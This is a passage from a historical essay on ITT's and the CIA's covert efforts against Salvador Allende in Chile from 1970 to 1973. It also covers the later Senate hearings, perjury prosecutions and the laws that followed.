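The CIA arguably stayed within the rules. The 40 Committee had decided how the government would spend its own money, and advising a private company cost nothing. The CIA could approve small, low-risk projects by itself. American law and policy did not obviously stop ITT from giving money to a Chilean politician, and a clumsy payment that became public would have embarrassed the government as well as the company.

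But the State Department had insisted on the ban mainly because it feared exposure. On 3 July, less than two weeks before Geneen met Broe, Charles Meyer, the assistant secretary for Latin America, told Korry that if the secret program became public, the United States would lose any hope of softening Allende's or Tomic's attitude after the election. Helping a large American company pay Alessandri through CIA assets carried the same risk and defeated the purpose of the ban, so the matter was too risky for the agency to properly settle alone.

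The CIA's later defence is unconvincing. Its list of myths states that the 40 Committee or President Nixon directed everything the agency did in the 1970 election. But the summary of its dealings with ITT, in the same file, says that before the election the CIA "actively pursued an advisory role" on how to use the company's funds for Alessandri. The 40 Committee had decided against supporting him, and Nixon did not order a coup until 15 September, so neither can have directed the advice unless there was an instruction that the investigators never found.

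CIA documents say that the station chief told Ambassador Korry that the agency was advising ITT about the payments to Alessandri's campaign, but not that the station was helping the company pass money to the National Party. The Senate staff's account of the campaign doesn't mention anyone telling the 40 Committee about either. When the committee met on 7 August, it did not reconsider its decision against backing a candidate. If its members didn't know about the ITT channels, they didn't know that the CIA's actions no longer matched that decision.

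### The result

On 4 September Allende won 36.3 percent of the vote, Alessandri 34.9 percent and Tomic 27.8 percent. The CIA gave figures of 36.6, 35.3 and 28.1 percent in a statement attached to Raymond Warren's memorandum *Chile* (1978). The CIA's figures add up to 100 percent and the first set to 99, so the CIA probably left out blank and spoiled ballots.

Alessandri lost by 1.4 percentage points despite the companies' $700,000. He might have done worse without the money, but the CIA had thought earlier in the year that he also needed help managing his campaign. In June Korry had estimated Alessandri's support at 36 to 37 percent and Allende's at 32 to 34, so Alessandri lost a little support over the summer and Allende gained a larger amount. Tomic finished about where Korry had expected.

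Since nobody had won a majority, Congress had to choose between Allende and Alessandri. It had faced the same choice in 1958, when Alessandri finished less than three points ahead of Allende, and had made Alessandri president. In 1964 Frei won a clear majority, so Congress did not have to choose.

Congress could legally choose the runner-up. But King had pointed out in his January 1964 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, that it had never passed over the candidate with the most votes, and he saw no sign that the public would approve if it did. By that custom, Allende's narrow lead entitled him to the presidency. Anyone who wanted to stop him had seven weeks to keep him out of office, either by persuading Congress to break the custom or by some other means.

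## Companies, the White House and the CIA in Chile, September 1970 to September 1973

### A second million dollars

Five days after Allende's narrow win, Harold Geneen told John McCone at an ITT board meeting in New York that he was ready to put up as much as $1 million for any government plan to deny Allende the presidency when the Chilean Congress voted on 24 October. The Church Committee dates the conversation to 9 September 1970. The money was meant to support a coalition of the two losing sides, whereas Geneen's offer that summer had been for Alessandri's campaign.

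Officials in Washington were working on much the same idea, which they called the Frei gambit. Congress would choose Alessandri, Alessandri would resign at once, and Frei could then legally stand in a new election. On 14 September the 40 Committee gave Ambassador Korry $250,000 for this plan. The only specific use proposed for the money was bribing congressmen, which officials soon saw would not work. Korry never spent the money, so the government had little need of Geneen's million.

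Accounts differ on who heard the offer. McCone said he took it to Kissinger and Helms within days, and neither gave him an answer. According to an article in the collection *Chile: The Balanced View*, the offer went to Kissinger's office, where the assistant who received it never passed it on. Both could be true if ITT made the offer twice, once through McCone and once through the staff. There is no sign that anyone accepted the money.

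ITT's people also disagreed about what the money was for. In March 1973, McCone told the multinationals subcommittee that it was to finance a coalition against Allende, the Monroe News-Star reported. The next day Edward Gerrity, an ITT senior vice president, testified under oath that it was for low-cost housing and farm programs, meant to improve the company's relations with Allende and dissuade him from taking its property. Senator Charles Percy, a former businessman and until then the company's friendliest questioner, called this "just unbelievable". He said that housing was hardly a matter to take to the CIA, according to the Pittsburgh Press.

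McCone's version is much more credible. He sat on ITT's board and had arranged Geneen's access to the CIA, so his testimony embarrassed him as well as the company. ITT had also just spent $350,000 trying to defeat Allende, whom Gerrity said it wanted to help.

### The government turns to the companies

Since 1964 the US government had turned away businessmen who offered money for secret work in Chile, but on 29 September 1970 it sought their help. The 40 Committee agreed that day that the Frei gambit was no longer viable, and neither was its second choice, a cabinet of military officers. Its members thought the Chilean armed forces would probably not act unless the economy got worse, and they wanted American companies to help make it worse.

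At the State Department, Under Secretary U. Alexis Johnson objected that moving from covert action to economic warfare would amount to a change in foreign policy. Assistant Secretary Charles Meyer thought the United States could let Allende take office and answer for his own mistakes, since he would not be around forever. Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, replied that a hands-off policy would look like giving up. The committee sided with him and had the State Department approach companies with interests in Chile.

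William Broe, who in July had refused to take ITT's money, now brought the company a list of things to do. Gerrity passed the list on to Geneen, and Archivo Chile reproduces it in Spanish:

- Banks should delay renewing credits or not renew them.
- American companies should drag their feet over sending money, making deliveries and shipping spare parts.
- Chile's savings and loan companies were already in trouble, and pressure would force them to close and so add to the tension.
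- Companies should withdraw all technical help and promise none in future, and those that could should close their doors.

The Church Committee dates Broe's meeting with ITT to 29 September, but Gerrity's report to Geneen puts it on the 28th. If Gerrity was right, Broe approached ITT a day before the 40 Committee authorized him to.

According to CIA documents, ITT took note of the proposals but "did not actively respond". The Church Committee's chronology says that ITT rejected them. Either way, ITT, which had twice offered $1 million to stop Allende, did not take up a plan to do so by wrecking the economy in which it did business. Chiltelco earned its money from Chilean telephone users, and ITT could hardly close it without destroying the property it was trying to save.

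The Providence Journal reported from the 1973 hearings that ITT had wanted the United States to wage economic warfare on Chile, or at least to threaten it. William Merriam, another ITT vice president, testified that a top CIA official had approved the company's plans to block Allende, and he once referred to Broe as "our man" in the agency. ITT and the government each wanted the other to apply the economic pressure and bear the cost.

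ITT did supply the CIA with information, the fourth of the six forms of involvement. According to the Chicago Tribune's account of the hearings, its employees in South America reported so well on Chilean politics that the CIA regularly sent messengers to ITT's Washington office to collect copies of their cables.

Washington's economic offensive contributed to a financial panic in Chile that autumn, but it did not change the vote in Congress. Intelligence analysts judged that American pressure would hurt Chile over several years, not several weeks, and that sanctions might give Allende an excuse to repudiate nearly $1 billion of debt to the United States.

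### Edwards, Kendall and Nixon's order

Two other businessmen got closer to Nixon than anyone from ITT is known to have. Agustín Edwards, who owned Chile's leading newspaper, *El Mercurio*, left the country on 10 September and stayed with Donald Kendall, the chief executive of PepsiCo and a friend and donor of Nixon's.

Edwards had breakfast with Kissinger and the attorney general, John Mitchell, on 14 September, according to the National Security Archive (2020). The Archive's *Agustín Edwards Eastman* (2017) dates the breakfast to 15 September, but a CIA memorandum, also published by the Archive, supports the earlier date. The memorandum records that Helms met Edwards and Kendall on the 14th at Kissinger's request, after Kissinger and Mitchell had seen both men.

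Edwards later told a Chilean judge that he and Helms had not discussed a coup or anything like one, but more than half of the CIA's record of the meeting concerns a coup's possible leaders and timing. Edwards went through the armed forces one by one and reported that eight of the navy's eleven admirals were against Allende. He had talked to General Camilo Valenzuela and several naval officers, who wanted to know whether Washington would recognize a government they installed and would send them supplies. He also warned Helms that Frei would probably "chicken out".

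Kendall saw Nixon the same day and told him what Edwards was saying. That evening Kissinger telephoned the president's scheduler to arrange a short visit by Edwards the next morning, before a German politician was due, and to keep the two visitors from meeting. For years this call was the only evidence of the appointment, and in 2017 the National Security Archive still considered the meeting unconfirmed. *CHILE'S COUP at 50* (2023) describes Nixon's internal schedule, which lists Edwards at 9:15 on 15 September. Nixon and Edwards therefore very likely met, but the schedule is not evidence of what they discussed. Edwards said he did not remember the meeting.

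At 3:25 that afternoon Nixon called in Helms, Kissinger and Mitchell and told Helms to keep Allende from office. Helms's notes of the twenty-minute meeting include "1 in 10 chance, perhaps, but save Chile" and "Make the economy scream." Nixon gave him 48 hours to produce a plan and at least $10 million to spend, ten times what Geneen had offered.

Helms later testified that he had the impression Nixon called the meeting because Edwards was in Washington and because of what Kendall had passed on. Helms attended the meeting, so his impression deserves some weight, but it concerns why Nixon acted that day, not why he wanted Allende gone. By then, American officials had been studying a coup for six weeks. On 5 August the State Department asked Korry about the prospects for one, and a secret annex to that month's policy review was titled "Extreme Option: Overthrow Allende". On 8 September Kissinger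 asked for a "cold blooded assessment" of a coup with American help. The next day, while Edwards was still in Chile, Broe told the CIA station in Santiago to establish direct contacts with the Chilean military.

Edwards may have mattered more for what he said about the chances of success. Viron Vaky, Kissinger's adviser on Latin America, summarized a new CIA paper for him in a memorandum of 14 September, *Chile -- 40 Committee Meeting, Monday -- September 14* (Vaky, 1970). The CIA judged that military action was impossible, that the armed forces were unwilling to seize power, and that it had no means of getting them to. Vaky himself opposed the whole enterprise and doubted that Allende was a mortal threat to the United States. On the same day, Edwards told Helms about generals and admirals who wanted only assurances. His report would have been very useful to a president looking for a reason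 to ignore the pessimists.

Neither Edwards nor Kendall is known to have asked for anything on behalf of PepsiCo. Edwards had a large business of his own to protect from Allende, and Kendall mattered because Nixon took him seriously as a friend. ITT got no reply from Kissinger, though it had far more at stake in Chile than any PepsiCo interest Kendall is known to have mentioned. Kendall's friendship with Nixon seems to have had more influence than ITT's offer of a million dollars.

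### The two tracks and the death of General Schneider

After 15 September the CIA worked against Allende on two tracks at once. Track I covered everything the 40 Committee had approved: the Frei gambit, economic pressure and propaganda. By the agency's partial count, the propaganda produced 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items in six weeks. The CIA also sent an agent to Santiago to offer Frei twice the covert money he had received in 1964 if he cooperated and ran again. Frei refused to interfere with the constitutional process.

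Track II was Nixon's order to bring about a military coup. Only a few people in the White House and the CIA knew about it. Track I also allowed for a coup, and Korry had permission to encourage one as long as Frei agreed to it. The usual description of Track I as political and Track II as the coup plan is therefore misleading. Under Track II, the CIA dealt with the officers directly and did not wait for Frei.

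The CIA's station in Santiago had only two agents in the Chilean military, and neither could start a coup, so it borrowed an American military attaché. Between 5 and 20 October it made 21 contacts with senior military and police officers and promised strong American support to those willing to stage a coup. Roberto Viaux, a retired general who had led an army revolt in 1969, headed one of the two main groups of plotters. Valenzuela, the general Edwards had mentioned, headed the other. Both groups planned to begin by kidnapping the army's commander-in-chief, General René Schneider, who opposed a coup.

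By 15 October officials in Washington had decided that Viaux would fail. The CIA warned him not to act yet and broke off contact on the 18th. It kept helping Valenzuela's group, which wanted tear gas and three submachine guns and received them on 22 October. That same day Viaux's men tried to seize Schneider on his way to work. He resisted, they shot him, and he died three days later. The plotting collapsed, and Congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35.

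The CIA had encouraged both groups in a coup that it knew would start with Schneider's abduction, and on the day he was shot it was arming other men who meant to kidnap him. The agency has always insisted that it took no part in the "bungled" kidnapping, which is true in a narrow sense, since the weapons apparently went to the group that did not carry it out and were later returned. In its report to Congress in 2000, the CIA acknowledged that it had later paid $35,000 to a member of Viaux's group, partly to keep their earlier contact secret.

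No American company is documented as having taken part in Track II. The nearest link is Guillermo Carey Tagle, whom the Office of the Historian's list of persons for its volume on Chile identifies both as a vice president of the Anaconda copper company in Chile and as Viaux's connection with the Christian Democrats. The entry doesn't show that he acted for Anaconda or knew about the kidnapping, and a Chilean businessman could have known Viaux for his own reasons.

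The evidence is stronger for Edwards, whose company was Chilean. He named possible coup leaders to Helms, the director of the CIA, and one of Edwards's contacts was the general whose group the agency armed five weeks later. On 18 September, three days after Nixon's order, Helms told Kissinger that CIA officers were still questioning Edwards. Edwards therefore supplied information that the agency could use in Track II, whether or not he knew about it.

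### Telephones, copper and credit

After the inauguration Nixon wanted to look correct in public while working to prevent Allende's success. "We'll be very cool and very correct," he told his advisers, according to the National Security Archive, while also "doing those things which will be a real message to Allende and others". In November 1970 he approved a policy that stopped new American aid, discouraged private investment and used American influence in international banks to cut off loans. It had a visible effect:

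| Source of credit or aid | Earlier | Under Allende |
|---|---|---|
| US bilateral aid | $35 million (1969) | $1.5 million (1971) |
| US Export-Import Bank credits | $29 million (1969) | None (1971) |
| Inter-American Development Bank loans | $46 million (1970) | $2 million (1972) |
| Short-term US commercial credit | About $300 million (Frei years) | About $30 million (1972) |

By late 1972, according to Chile's economy ministry, almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine were idle for lack of spare parts or tires. Washington was only partly responsible for such problems. Private banks had commercial reasons to be wary, copper miners went on strike, and the CIA's defenders blamed Allende's own policies, under which Chile spent reserves of nearly $400 million. Chile also found other lenders, obtaining about $600 million in credits from socialist and Western sources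 in 1972, and renegotiated $800 million of debt. The Church Committee's staff declined to say whether foreign or domestic causes did more to bring Allende down, but concluded that political opposition to him shaped American economic policy more than technical judgments about Chile's finances did.

This policy began before the copper companies lost their mines, but their losses became part of it. In May 1971, the Export-Import Bank made known that it would hold up a $21 million credit for Boeing airliners. The Chilean Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the mines in July, and in September Allende announced that he would deduct past "excess profits" from the compensation, a calculation that left the companies owing Chile money. After that, the companies' claims became a major factor in U.S. policy. In the talks on Chile's foreign debt, the United States was the only creditor that refused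 to reschedule payments until Chile moved on compensation, and it pressed the other creditors to refuse too.

On 29 September 1971, the Chilean government also took over the running of Chiltelco, which ITT partly owned. The government and ITT continued to negotiate a price. In May 1972, after a newspaper columnist published ITT's internal papers on its efforts of 1970, Allende asked Congress to expropriate ITT's share of Chiltelco.

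In October 1971, according to ITT documents described by the Star-News, Secretary of State William Rogers met representatives of ITT and other large companies in his office. He told them that Nixon ran a "business administration" that would try to help them, and he reportedly suggested that they organize a boycott of spare parts for Chile. The documents are one side's notes of the meeting, but if they are accurate, Rogers was proposing that companies do what Broe had asked ITT to do a year earlier.

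ITT also sent the White House an 18-point plan to ensure that Allende "does not get through the crucial next six months". The White House rejected it. The Church Committee's chronology lists the plan under October 1970, which is probably a mistake for October 1971. In October 1970 Allende hadn't yet taken office, and the obvious aim would have been to keep him out. The later date also fits better because ITT had just lost control of Chiltelco.

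ITT kept trying to persuade officials to bring Allende down well after his inauguration. According to the CIA's summary of its dealings with ITT, the two exchanged information occasionally after November 1970 but had no "action program" together. The agency had a motive to deny joint action, but the summary openly acknowledges the advice it gave ITT before the election, which makes its account of the later period somewhat more believable.

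### *El Mercurio*

Support for Edwards's newspaper, *El Mercurio*, was the one operation that both ITT and the CIA are known to have paid for while Allende was president. CIA agents on the staff had been placing material in the paper for years, including more than one editorial a day during the 1970 campaign. After Allende took office, the paper lost government advertising and had trouble with newsprint. The 40 Committee authorized $700,000 for it on 9 September 1971 and another $965,000 on 11 April 1972. Nixon personally approved the first sum and was willing to go above $1 million if necessary to keep the paper going.

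The CIA spent about $1.5 million of this, mostly on bills, debts and monthly losses. The money could buy far more than that sum suggests, because a dollar often bought five times as many escudos on the black market as at the official rate.

The stated reason for the payments was that Allende was trying to silence the press. He did put *El Mercurio* under financial pressure, but a month before the first payment, an American intelligence estimate had found that the paper was managing to keep its independence. It kept publishing and attacking him until the end of his government. In June 1973 a court ordered it closed for six days for inciting subversion, but an appeals court overturned the order the next day.

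ITT's payments are harder to trace. According to the National Security Archive, CIA records show that the company paid Edwards's group in $100,000 instalments through a Swiss bank account. The Church Committee's staff referred more cautiously to money for individuals associated with the paper. Neither source gives a total or the date of the last payment.

In May 1973 the CIA station listed the *El Mercurio* newspaper chain among the most militant parts of the opposition. It reported that these groups wanted to create conflict that would lead to military intervention and were trying to coordinate with sympathetic officers, but that none of them had a clear idea how this would happen. After the coup, the CIA wrote that its propaganda project, in which the paper was central, had played "a significant role in setting the stage". The officials who wrote this had a reason to exaggerate, because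 they were asking for more money for the project, but an agency anxious to deny responsibility would normally avoid such a claim.

### September 1973

In the March 1973 elections, Allende's opponents failed to win the two-thirds of the Senate that might have let them impeach him. Strikes by truck owners and other businesses spread that summer, and the strikers' unions could not have paid for them alone. The CIA station proposed giving the strikers $25,000, but Ambassador Nathaniel Davis objected and Washington never approved the payment. On 20 August the 40 Committee authorized $1 million for opposition parties and private groups, on condition that Davis and the State Department agreed, but no one spent the money before the coup.

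In November 1972 the CIA learned that a business group it supported had broken the rule against helping strikers by passing them $2,800. It rebuked the group but gave it more money the following month. Nobody has established how much of the larger sums that the agency gave to parties also reached strikers.

CIA officers were also in touch with the military plotters. From January 1972 they could reach the leader of the group they thought most likely to succeed through an intermediary. They drew up lists of people to arrest and buildings to seize in a coup, though the agency said it never gave these to the Chileans. In December 1971 they gave a Chilean officer a packet, including a forged letter, meant to persuade the army that Allende was letting Cuban intelligence spy on its commanders. When the CIA's Santiago station suggested that the aim of this work should be a coup, headquarters answered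 that it had no authority for that.

The Church Committee's staff found no evidence that the United States took a direct covert part in the coup of 11 September, but they thought it had probably given Chilean officers the impression that it would not mind one, through its hostility to Allende, its contacts with plotters and Track II. They also thought that American officials might sometimes have encouraged plots rather than just watched them.

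The CIA's own denial was stronger. William Nelson, its former head of covert operations, told the committee "categorically" that the agency had neither encouraged nor supported the coup and had never tried to destabilize Allende's government. His claim about destabilization is hard to reconcile with the policy of November 1970, and this makes his denial about the coup less credible. In a 2000 report to Congress, the CIA again said it had not instigated the coup, but conceded that it had known of the plotting, had not discouraged it, and had probably seemed to condone it.

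Papers released since then have added more about 1970 than about 1973. The State Department's volume on Chile printed a fuller text of Helms's conversation with Edwards, and White House schedules released later strengthened the case that Edwards met Nixon. In August 2023 the CIA released two of the president's daily intelligence briefs (National Security Archive, 2023). In the brief of 8 September 1973, the CIA told Nixon that there was "no evidence of a coordinated tri-service coup plan". In the brief for the morning of the coup, it said that the officers were determined to act but might still lack such a plan.

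These briefs count against the idea that Washington was directing the coup, since a government running an operation would not normally tell its president that the plan might not exist. They are not conclusive, because the CIA often did not tell its analysts what its operations officers were doing. The Los Angeles Times (2023) judged that the documents did not substantially change the story. The documents also do not change the evidence of American hostility. Kissinger later spoke of having "created the conditions as best as possible" for the coup.

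The evidence on ITT's role in 1973 is very thin. The company had lobbied for Allende's removal and had sent money to people at a newspaper that was working toward military intervention. If any of that money was still arriving in 1973, ITT helped to pay for part of the campaign that preceded the coup. The Church Committee's findings do not show that ITT financed the strikers, paid or armed officers, or knew the date of the coup. *ITT in Chile* asked in 1972 why anyone should believe that the company had given up in November 1970 on overthrowing Allende. Judging by the 18-point plan, it very probably had not. But the US government had adopted for itself many of the tactics that resembled ITT's proposals.

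### The dictatorship

Soldiers and police began killing Allende's supporters within days of the coup, some by summary execution. In October 1975 a United Nations report listed eleven places where the authorities questioned prisoners "by methods amounting to torture". Pinochet had refused to let the investigators into Chile. That June he had declared there would be no elections in his lifetime or his successor's. He held power until 1990. Chile's official truth commissions later recognized more than 3,000 people killed or made to disappear by state agents and others in those years, and tens of thousands who survived political imprisonment and torture.

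The CIA cut its covert budget for Chile sharply after the coup but kept funding *El Mercurio* until June 1974 to improve the junta's reputation. Two CIA collaborators helped the junta write a book justifying the overthrow, and others worked on the first version of the junta's economic plan. The agency also resumed work with the Chilean security services. It told them not to use its help for political repression, but its officials acknowledged that support against foreign subversion could be used equally well against Chileans.

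## How ITT's role was exposed and what investigators and courts did

ITT kept its dealings over Chile out of the newspapers for about eighteen months. In March 1972, Jack Anderson, a syndicated columnist in Washington, obtained internal company papers and published a series of columns based on them. Two Senate inquiries, a dispute over insurance money and several criminal cases followed. Company executives and government officials misled the investigators or kept quiet about what was not yet public.

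### Anderson's columns

The papers were mostly memos and reports that ITT's staff had sent one another in the autumn of 1970. They described the company's offers of money to stop Allende and the CIA's suggestions for damaging the Chilean economy. ITT's staff called the CIA the "McLean Agency", after a Virginia suburb near its headquarters. *ITT in Chile*, which reprinted the memos that April, predicted that they might destroy the company's chances of compensation.

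Two of ITT's men in Santiago, Harold Hendrix and Robert Berrellez, had been newspaper reporters, and Hendrix had won a Pulitzer Prize. Sobel writes that they worked directly under Edward Gerrity, who ran ITT's public relations.

At least one journalist had seen an ITT report on Chile long before Anderson did. The columnist Charles Bartlett based a September 1970 column on one and paraphrased parts of it, but he didn't tell his readers that the report also described what the CIA and ITT were doing. "I was only interested in the political analysis," he later explained in an article from the journalism review *MORE*. The CIA filed that article with Elder (1974), a memorandum by the head of its history staff.

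ITT and the Chilean government were still negotiating over Chiltelco when the columns appeared. According to Sobel, the government had offered a little over $13 million in April 1971 for a stake that ITT valued at $153 million. After the columns appeared, Chile broke off the talks and moved to expropriate Chiltelco. In December 1972, President Salvador Allende told the United Nations that a financial and economic blockade of Chile had been "terrifyingly" effective, according to a Chicago Tribune article published during the Senate hearings.

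The columns left a misleading impression of the American government. According to *Making Mischief Abroad* (Szulc, 1973), people assumed that ITT had been the aggressive party and that the Nixon administration had largely ignored its pleas. The papers also did not reveal the $350,000 that ITT had paid to Allende's opponents before the election.

### The hearings of 1973

Senator Church's multinationals subcommittee subpoenaed three volumes of ITT's correspondence before opening its hearings on the company in March 1973. McCone and Gerrity contradicted each other about the purpose of Geneen's $1 million, and other ITT witnesses tried to distance themselves from their own memos.

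The senators had more trouble getting answers from the government. They wanted to ask Secretary of State William Rogers about his meeting with ITT and other companies in October 1971, but his department proposed sending a Latin America specialist instead. Viron Vaky, Kissinger's former adviser, didn't reply to their invitation. Government witnesses refused to say what the 40 Committee had decided after the Chilean election. The Monroe News-Star quoted an unnamed senator who said the panel was satisfied for the time being that the CIA and ITT had only exchanged information before the vote. The CIA's files later showed that this was wrong.

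The subcommittee published its report on 21 June 1973, concluding that ITT had "overstepped the line of acceptable corporate behavior". It also criticized the CIA for trying to use an American company to influence Chilean politics, and asked whether the 40 Committee had considered where covert intervention might lead. Laurence Stern of the Washington Post reported that earlier drafts had harshly criticized McCone for his conflict of interest as both a director of ITT and a consultant to the CIA. Subcommittee members had insisted on removing those passages.

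Church did not think ITT had broken any law by offering the CIA money, and said he was surprised to find that no law forbade it. Representative Charles Rangel of New York had already written to the attorney general to argue that the offer might violate the federal bribery statutes. Despite his own view, Church sent the report to the Justice Department's criminal division.

At ITT's annual meeting that spring, a shareholder challenged Geneen about McCone's efforts. "I think we did right," Geneen answered, and he regretted only that the company had failed to persuade the government to take a stronger position. Nicholas von Hoffman reported the exchange in the Washington Post. Geneen's answer was hard to reconcile with his executives' recent testimony that the money was meant for housing and farms.

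### The insurance claim

The testimony of ITT's witnesses could affect the company's $92.5 million claim for the loss of Chiltelco. ITT had filed the claim with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, the government agency that insured American investments abroad. The Chicago Tribune explained that ITT would get nothing if its own activities in Chile turned out to have provoked the expropriation.

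In April 1973 the insurer refused to pay, saying ITT had broken the terms of its policy by its conduct over Chile and by failing to disclose that conduct. ITT took the dispute to arbitration. The arbitrators heard the case in June 1974 and ruled for ITT that November. Early in 1975 the insurer settled for roughly the amount of the claim, partly in cash and partly by guaranteeing money that Chile's military government had agreed to pay ITT.

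ITT had a respectable case that it had not provoked the takeover. Allende had said before the election that he meant to bring the telephone company under Chilean ownership, and his government took over its management six months before Anderson's columns appeared, so he could hardly have been reacting to offers he didn't yet know about. The insurer's better argument was that ITT's conduct, once it became public, had ended talks that might have reduced the loss.

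But when the arbitrators decided that a public insurer should pay for ITT's loss, they very probably didn't know about the $350,000, the most damaging fact about the company's conduct. It became public a year after their decision. Prosecutors later charged Gerrity and Berrellez with making false statements at the June 1974 hearing about what the company had done in Chile. The case never reached a verdict, so it isn't certain that they lied. It also isn't certain that the truth would have changed the arbitrators' decision.

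### What the Church Committee found

President Gerald Ford acknowledged the covert operations in Chile on 16 September 1974. The following year the Church Committee's staff, who had access to the CIA's files, disclosed the $350,000 that ITT had paid and the agency's advice on paying it. ITT's witnesses had left both out of their testimony.

The testimony of 1973 looks very bad beside the staff's findings:

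- Harold Geneen said that ITT "didn't contribute money to any person or to any agency of government" to block Allende's election, in a statement quoted by Sobel. ITT's $350,000 had gone to Alessandri's side.
- Edward Gerrity also denied that ITT had paid Allende's opponents, according to Pound (1978), in *2 ITT Executives Face Trial for Lying in '73 Chile Probe*.
- Robert Berrellez denied knowing of any joint operation by the CIA and ITT, according to Kaplan and Rothenberg (1979), in *The Berrellez Case*. He had been in Santiago while ITT and the CIA were meeting there.
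- Richard Helms said that the CIA had given no money to Allende's opponents, according to the New York Times' *Two I.T.T. Officials Are Accused by U.S. of Perjury on Chile* (1978). The agency had given them millions.

Geneen had chosen his words carefully. Alessandri was running against Allende, so there was little difference between using the $350,000 to elect Alessandri and using it to block Allende, though a lawyer might argue that it was meant only for the first. Geneen also denied that ITT had taken part in a plot for a military coup, and no evidence has contradicted him on that.

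ITT had told the CIA about its payments in 1970, so the agency had good reason to know in 1973 that some of the company's testimony was false. The Church Committee described this as a dilemma, because correcting a company that had helped the CIA might reveal the agency's sources or ongoing operations. The CIA also had another reason to stay silent, since its former director had misled the Senate about the same events.

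Congress had also done little to find out for itself. Between 1963 and 1974 the 40 Committee and its predecessors approved thirty-three covert projects in Chile, and the CIA briefed Congress in some form on eight of them. These briefings covered about $7.1 million of the more than $13 million the agency spent, and some came after the fact. The CIA's records list fifty-three briefings on Chile from 1964 to 1974, so the committees had many chances to ask. The staff concluded that the CIA had not volunteered details and Congress had usually not asked for them.

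### The prosecutions

Hendrix was the first to admit an offence. In November 1976 he pleaded guilty to withholding information from the multinationals subcommittee, a misdemeanour, and agreed to help the prosecutors.

In October 1977 the Justice Department let Helms plead no contest to a misdemeanour, which meant he accepted punishment without admitting guilt. He argued that his oath as CIA director had bound him to protect secrets, and he had threatened to disclose some in his defence if the case went to trial. The judge fined him $2,000 and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. Former colleagues took up a collection and paid the fine.

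On 20 March 1978, with the five-year time limit on most of the charges about to expire, the Justice Department charged Gerrity and Berrellez with six felonies each. Both faced three counts of perjury and charges of obstructing the Senate's investigation and making false statements at the insurance arbitration. Prosecutors also accused Gerrity of inducing Hendrix to lie, and Berrellez of conspiring with Hendrix and others. Each man faced up to 30 years in prison. ITT kept both men on as executives and said it expected the courts to clear them.

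The conspiracy charge contained the most serious allegation about the CIA. According to the Washington Post's *2 ITT Aides Charged in Chile Probe*, prosecutors said that on 9 April 1972, within weeks of Anderson's columns, Berrellez told a CIA official that he and Hendrix had agreed to deny knowing any of the agency's officers in Latin America. If so, someone at the CIA knew eleven months before the hearings that ITT's men intended to mislead investigators. Prosecutors also alleged that Hendrix passed a company document to a CIA officer, Jonathan Hanke, in January 1973, around the time the Senate was demanding ITT's papers. The Justice Department never considered naming the CIA as a conspirator.

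The department also investigated Geneen but did not charge him. Benjamin Civiletti, the acting deputy attorney general, said that the law depended on "provable facts", not on a person's seniority. The department didn't explain its decision further. A member of the subcommittee's staff who had questioned ITT's witnesses told the New York Times that Geneen deserved a prize for fiction, but Geneen's careful wording may have helped him.

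### Secrets in the courtroom

CIA director Stansfield Turner met Attorney General Griffin Bell four days before the charges to warn him that the trials might reveal secrets. Bell went ahead with the charges, and said that a policy of never prosecuting such cases would give people "a license".

Prosecutors then narrowed their cases. On 8 August 1978 they announced they would not pursue three of the six counts against Gerrity, "to safeguard national security and U.S. foreign intelligence interests", according to the Washington Star's *3 Charges Dropped Against ITT Executive* (1978). When Berrellez's trial opened on 23 October, they removed references to Hernán Cubillos, a former newspaper executive who was by then Pinochet's foreign minister. Berrellez's lawyer, Patrick Wall, had asked for CIA documents about Cubillos.

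Prosecutors also wanted the judge, Aubrey Robinson, to limit what Wall could raise before the jury. They argued that much of the secret material was irrelevant and that revealing it might endanger unrelated intelligence sources. Wall answered that the CIA was trying to restrict the defence. On 24 October Robinson refused the request and dismissed the jury. He gave prosecutors six days to decide whether to disclose the CIA's secrets at trial or drop the case, according to the Baltimore Sun's *Bring Out CIA Data or Drop Case, U.S. Told*.

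A Senate report had recently named this problem "graymail", in which the defence keeps asking for information until it finds something the government will not give up. The Washington Post's *ITT Jury Dismissed, Deadline Set* used the term for these cases, but the term isn't wholly fair to Berrellez. According to sealed transcripts mailed anonymously to *The Nation*, Wall claimed to have evidence that CIA officers, acting on orders from above, had got his client to lie. Kaplan and Rothenberg confirmed that the transcripts were authentic, though this doesn't prove Wall's claim. If he was right, some of the secrets the government was protecting were evidence of its own part in the offence.

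The government dropped the charges against Berrellez in February 1979 because it was unwilling to risk revealing national secrets in open court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *R. Berrellez; ITT Inquiry Figure*. Gerrity never went to trial either, and nobody from ITT went to prison over the testimony. Sobel reports that, in a separate matter, the head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission charged in November 1978 that ITT had spent $8.7 million between 1970 and 1975 on illegal activities in Chile and several other countries. ITT replied that its payments had been lawful where it made them.

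### What the new laws covered

In June 1973, five senators, including Church and Charles Percy, proposed a bill that would have made it a crime for an American to offer or give money to a US agency to influence a foreign election. It would also have forbidden officials to accept such money or to ask Americans to support a foreign candidate or party. Offenders would have faced fines and prison.

The bill would have covered only some of the conduct that prompted it. It would have applied to Geneen's offers to the CIA, and perhaps to the agency's hint in Santiago that Alessandri needed money, but ITT could still have paid Alessandri directly. The bill would not clearly have stopped Broe from urging companies to put pressure on the Chilean economy, since he wasn't asking them to fund a candidate. It also might not have applied to PBFORTUNE, the CIA's 1952 plot in Guatemala, which didn't involve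 an election.

The bill did not become law, but in 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American companies to pay foreign officials, parties or candidates to win or keep business. The act could apply to a gift like ITT's to Alessandri if prosecutors proved that ITT meant it to protect the company's contract.

Congress had more success making the CIA report its operations. Section 662 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1974, usually called the Hughes-Ryan amendment, barred the CIA from spending money on covert action abroad unless the president found the operation important to national security. The CIA director then had to notify six congressional committees. The rule would have applied even to a secret coup order like Track II.

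Covert action remained lawful, and the rule exempted operations meant only to gather intelligence, which was a large exception for companies. In February 1974 Newsday reported, in an article filed with Elder's memorandum, that about 200 CIA agents were working abroad under cover in American firms, which knew who they were. The CIA reimbursed the firms for the agents' pay. It could continue such arrangements for intelligence work without telling the six committees, although the agents might also affect foreign politics.

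The 1991 law that replaced the amendment deals with outside help more directly. It requires the president to state in the finding whether any third party will fund a covert action or take a significant part in it. The requirement does not cover the government's own contractors.

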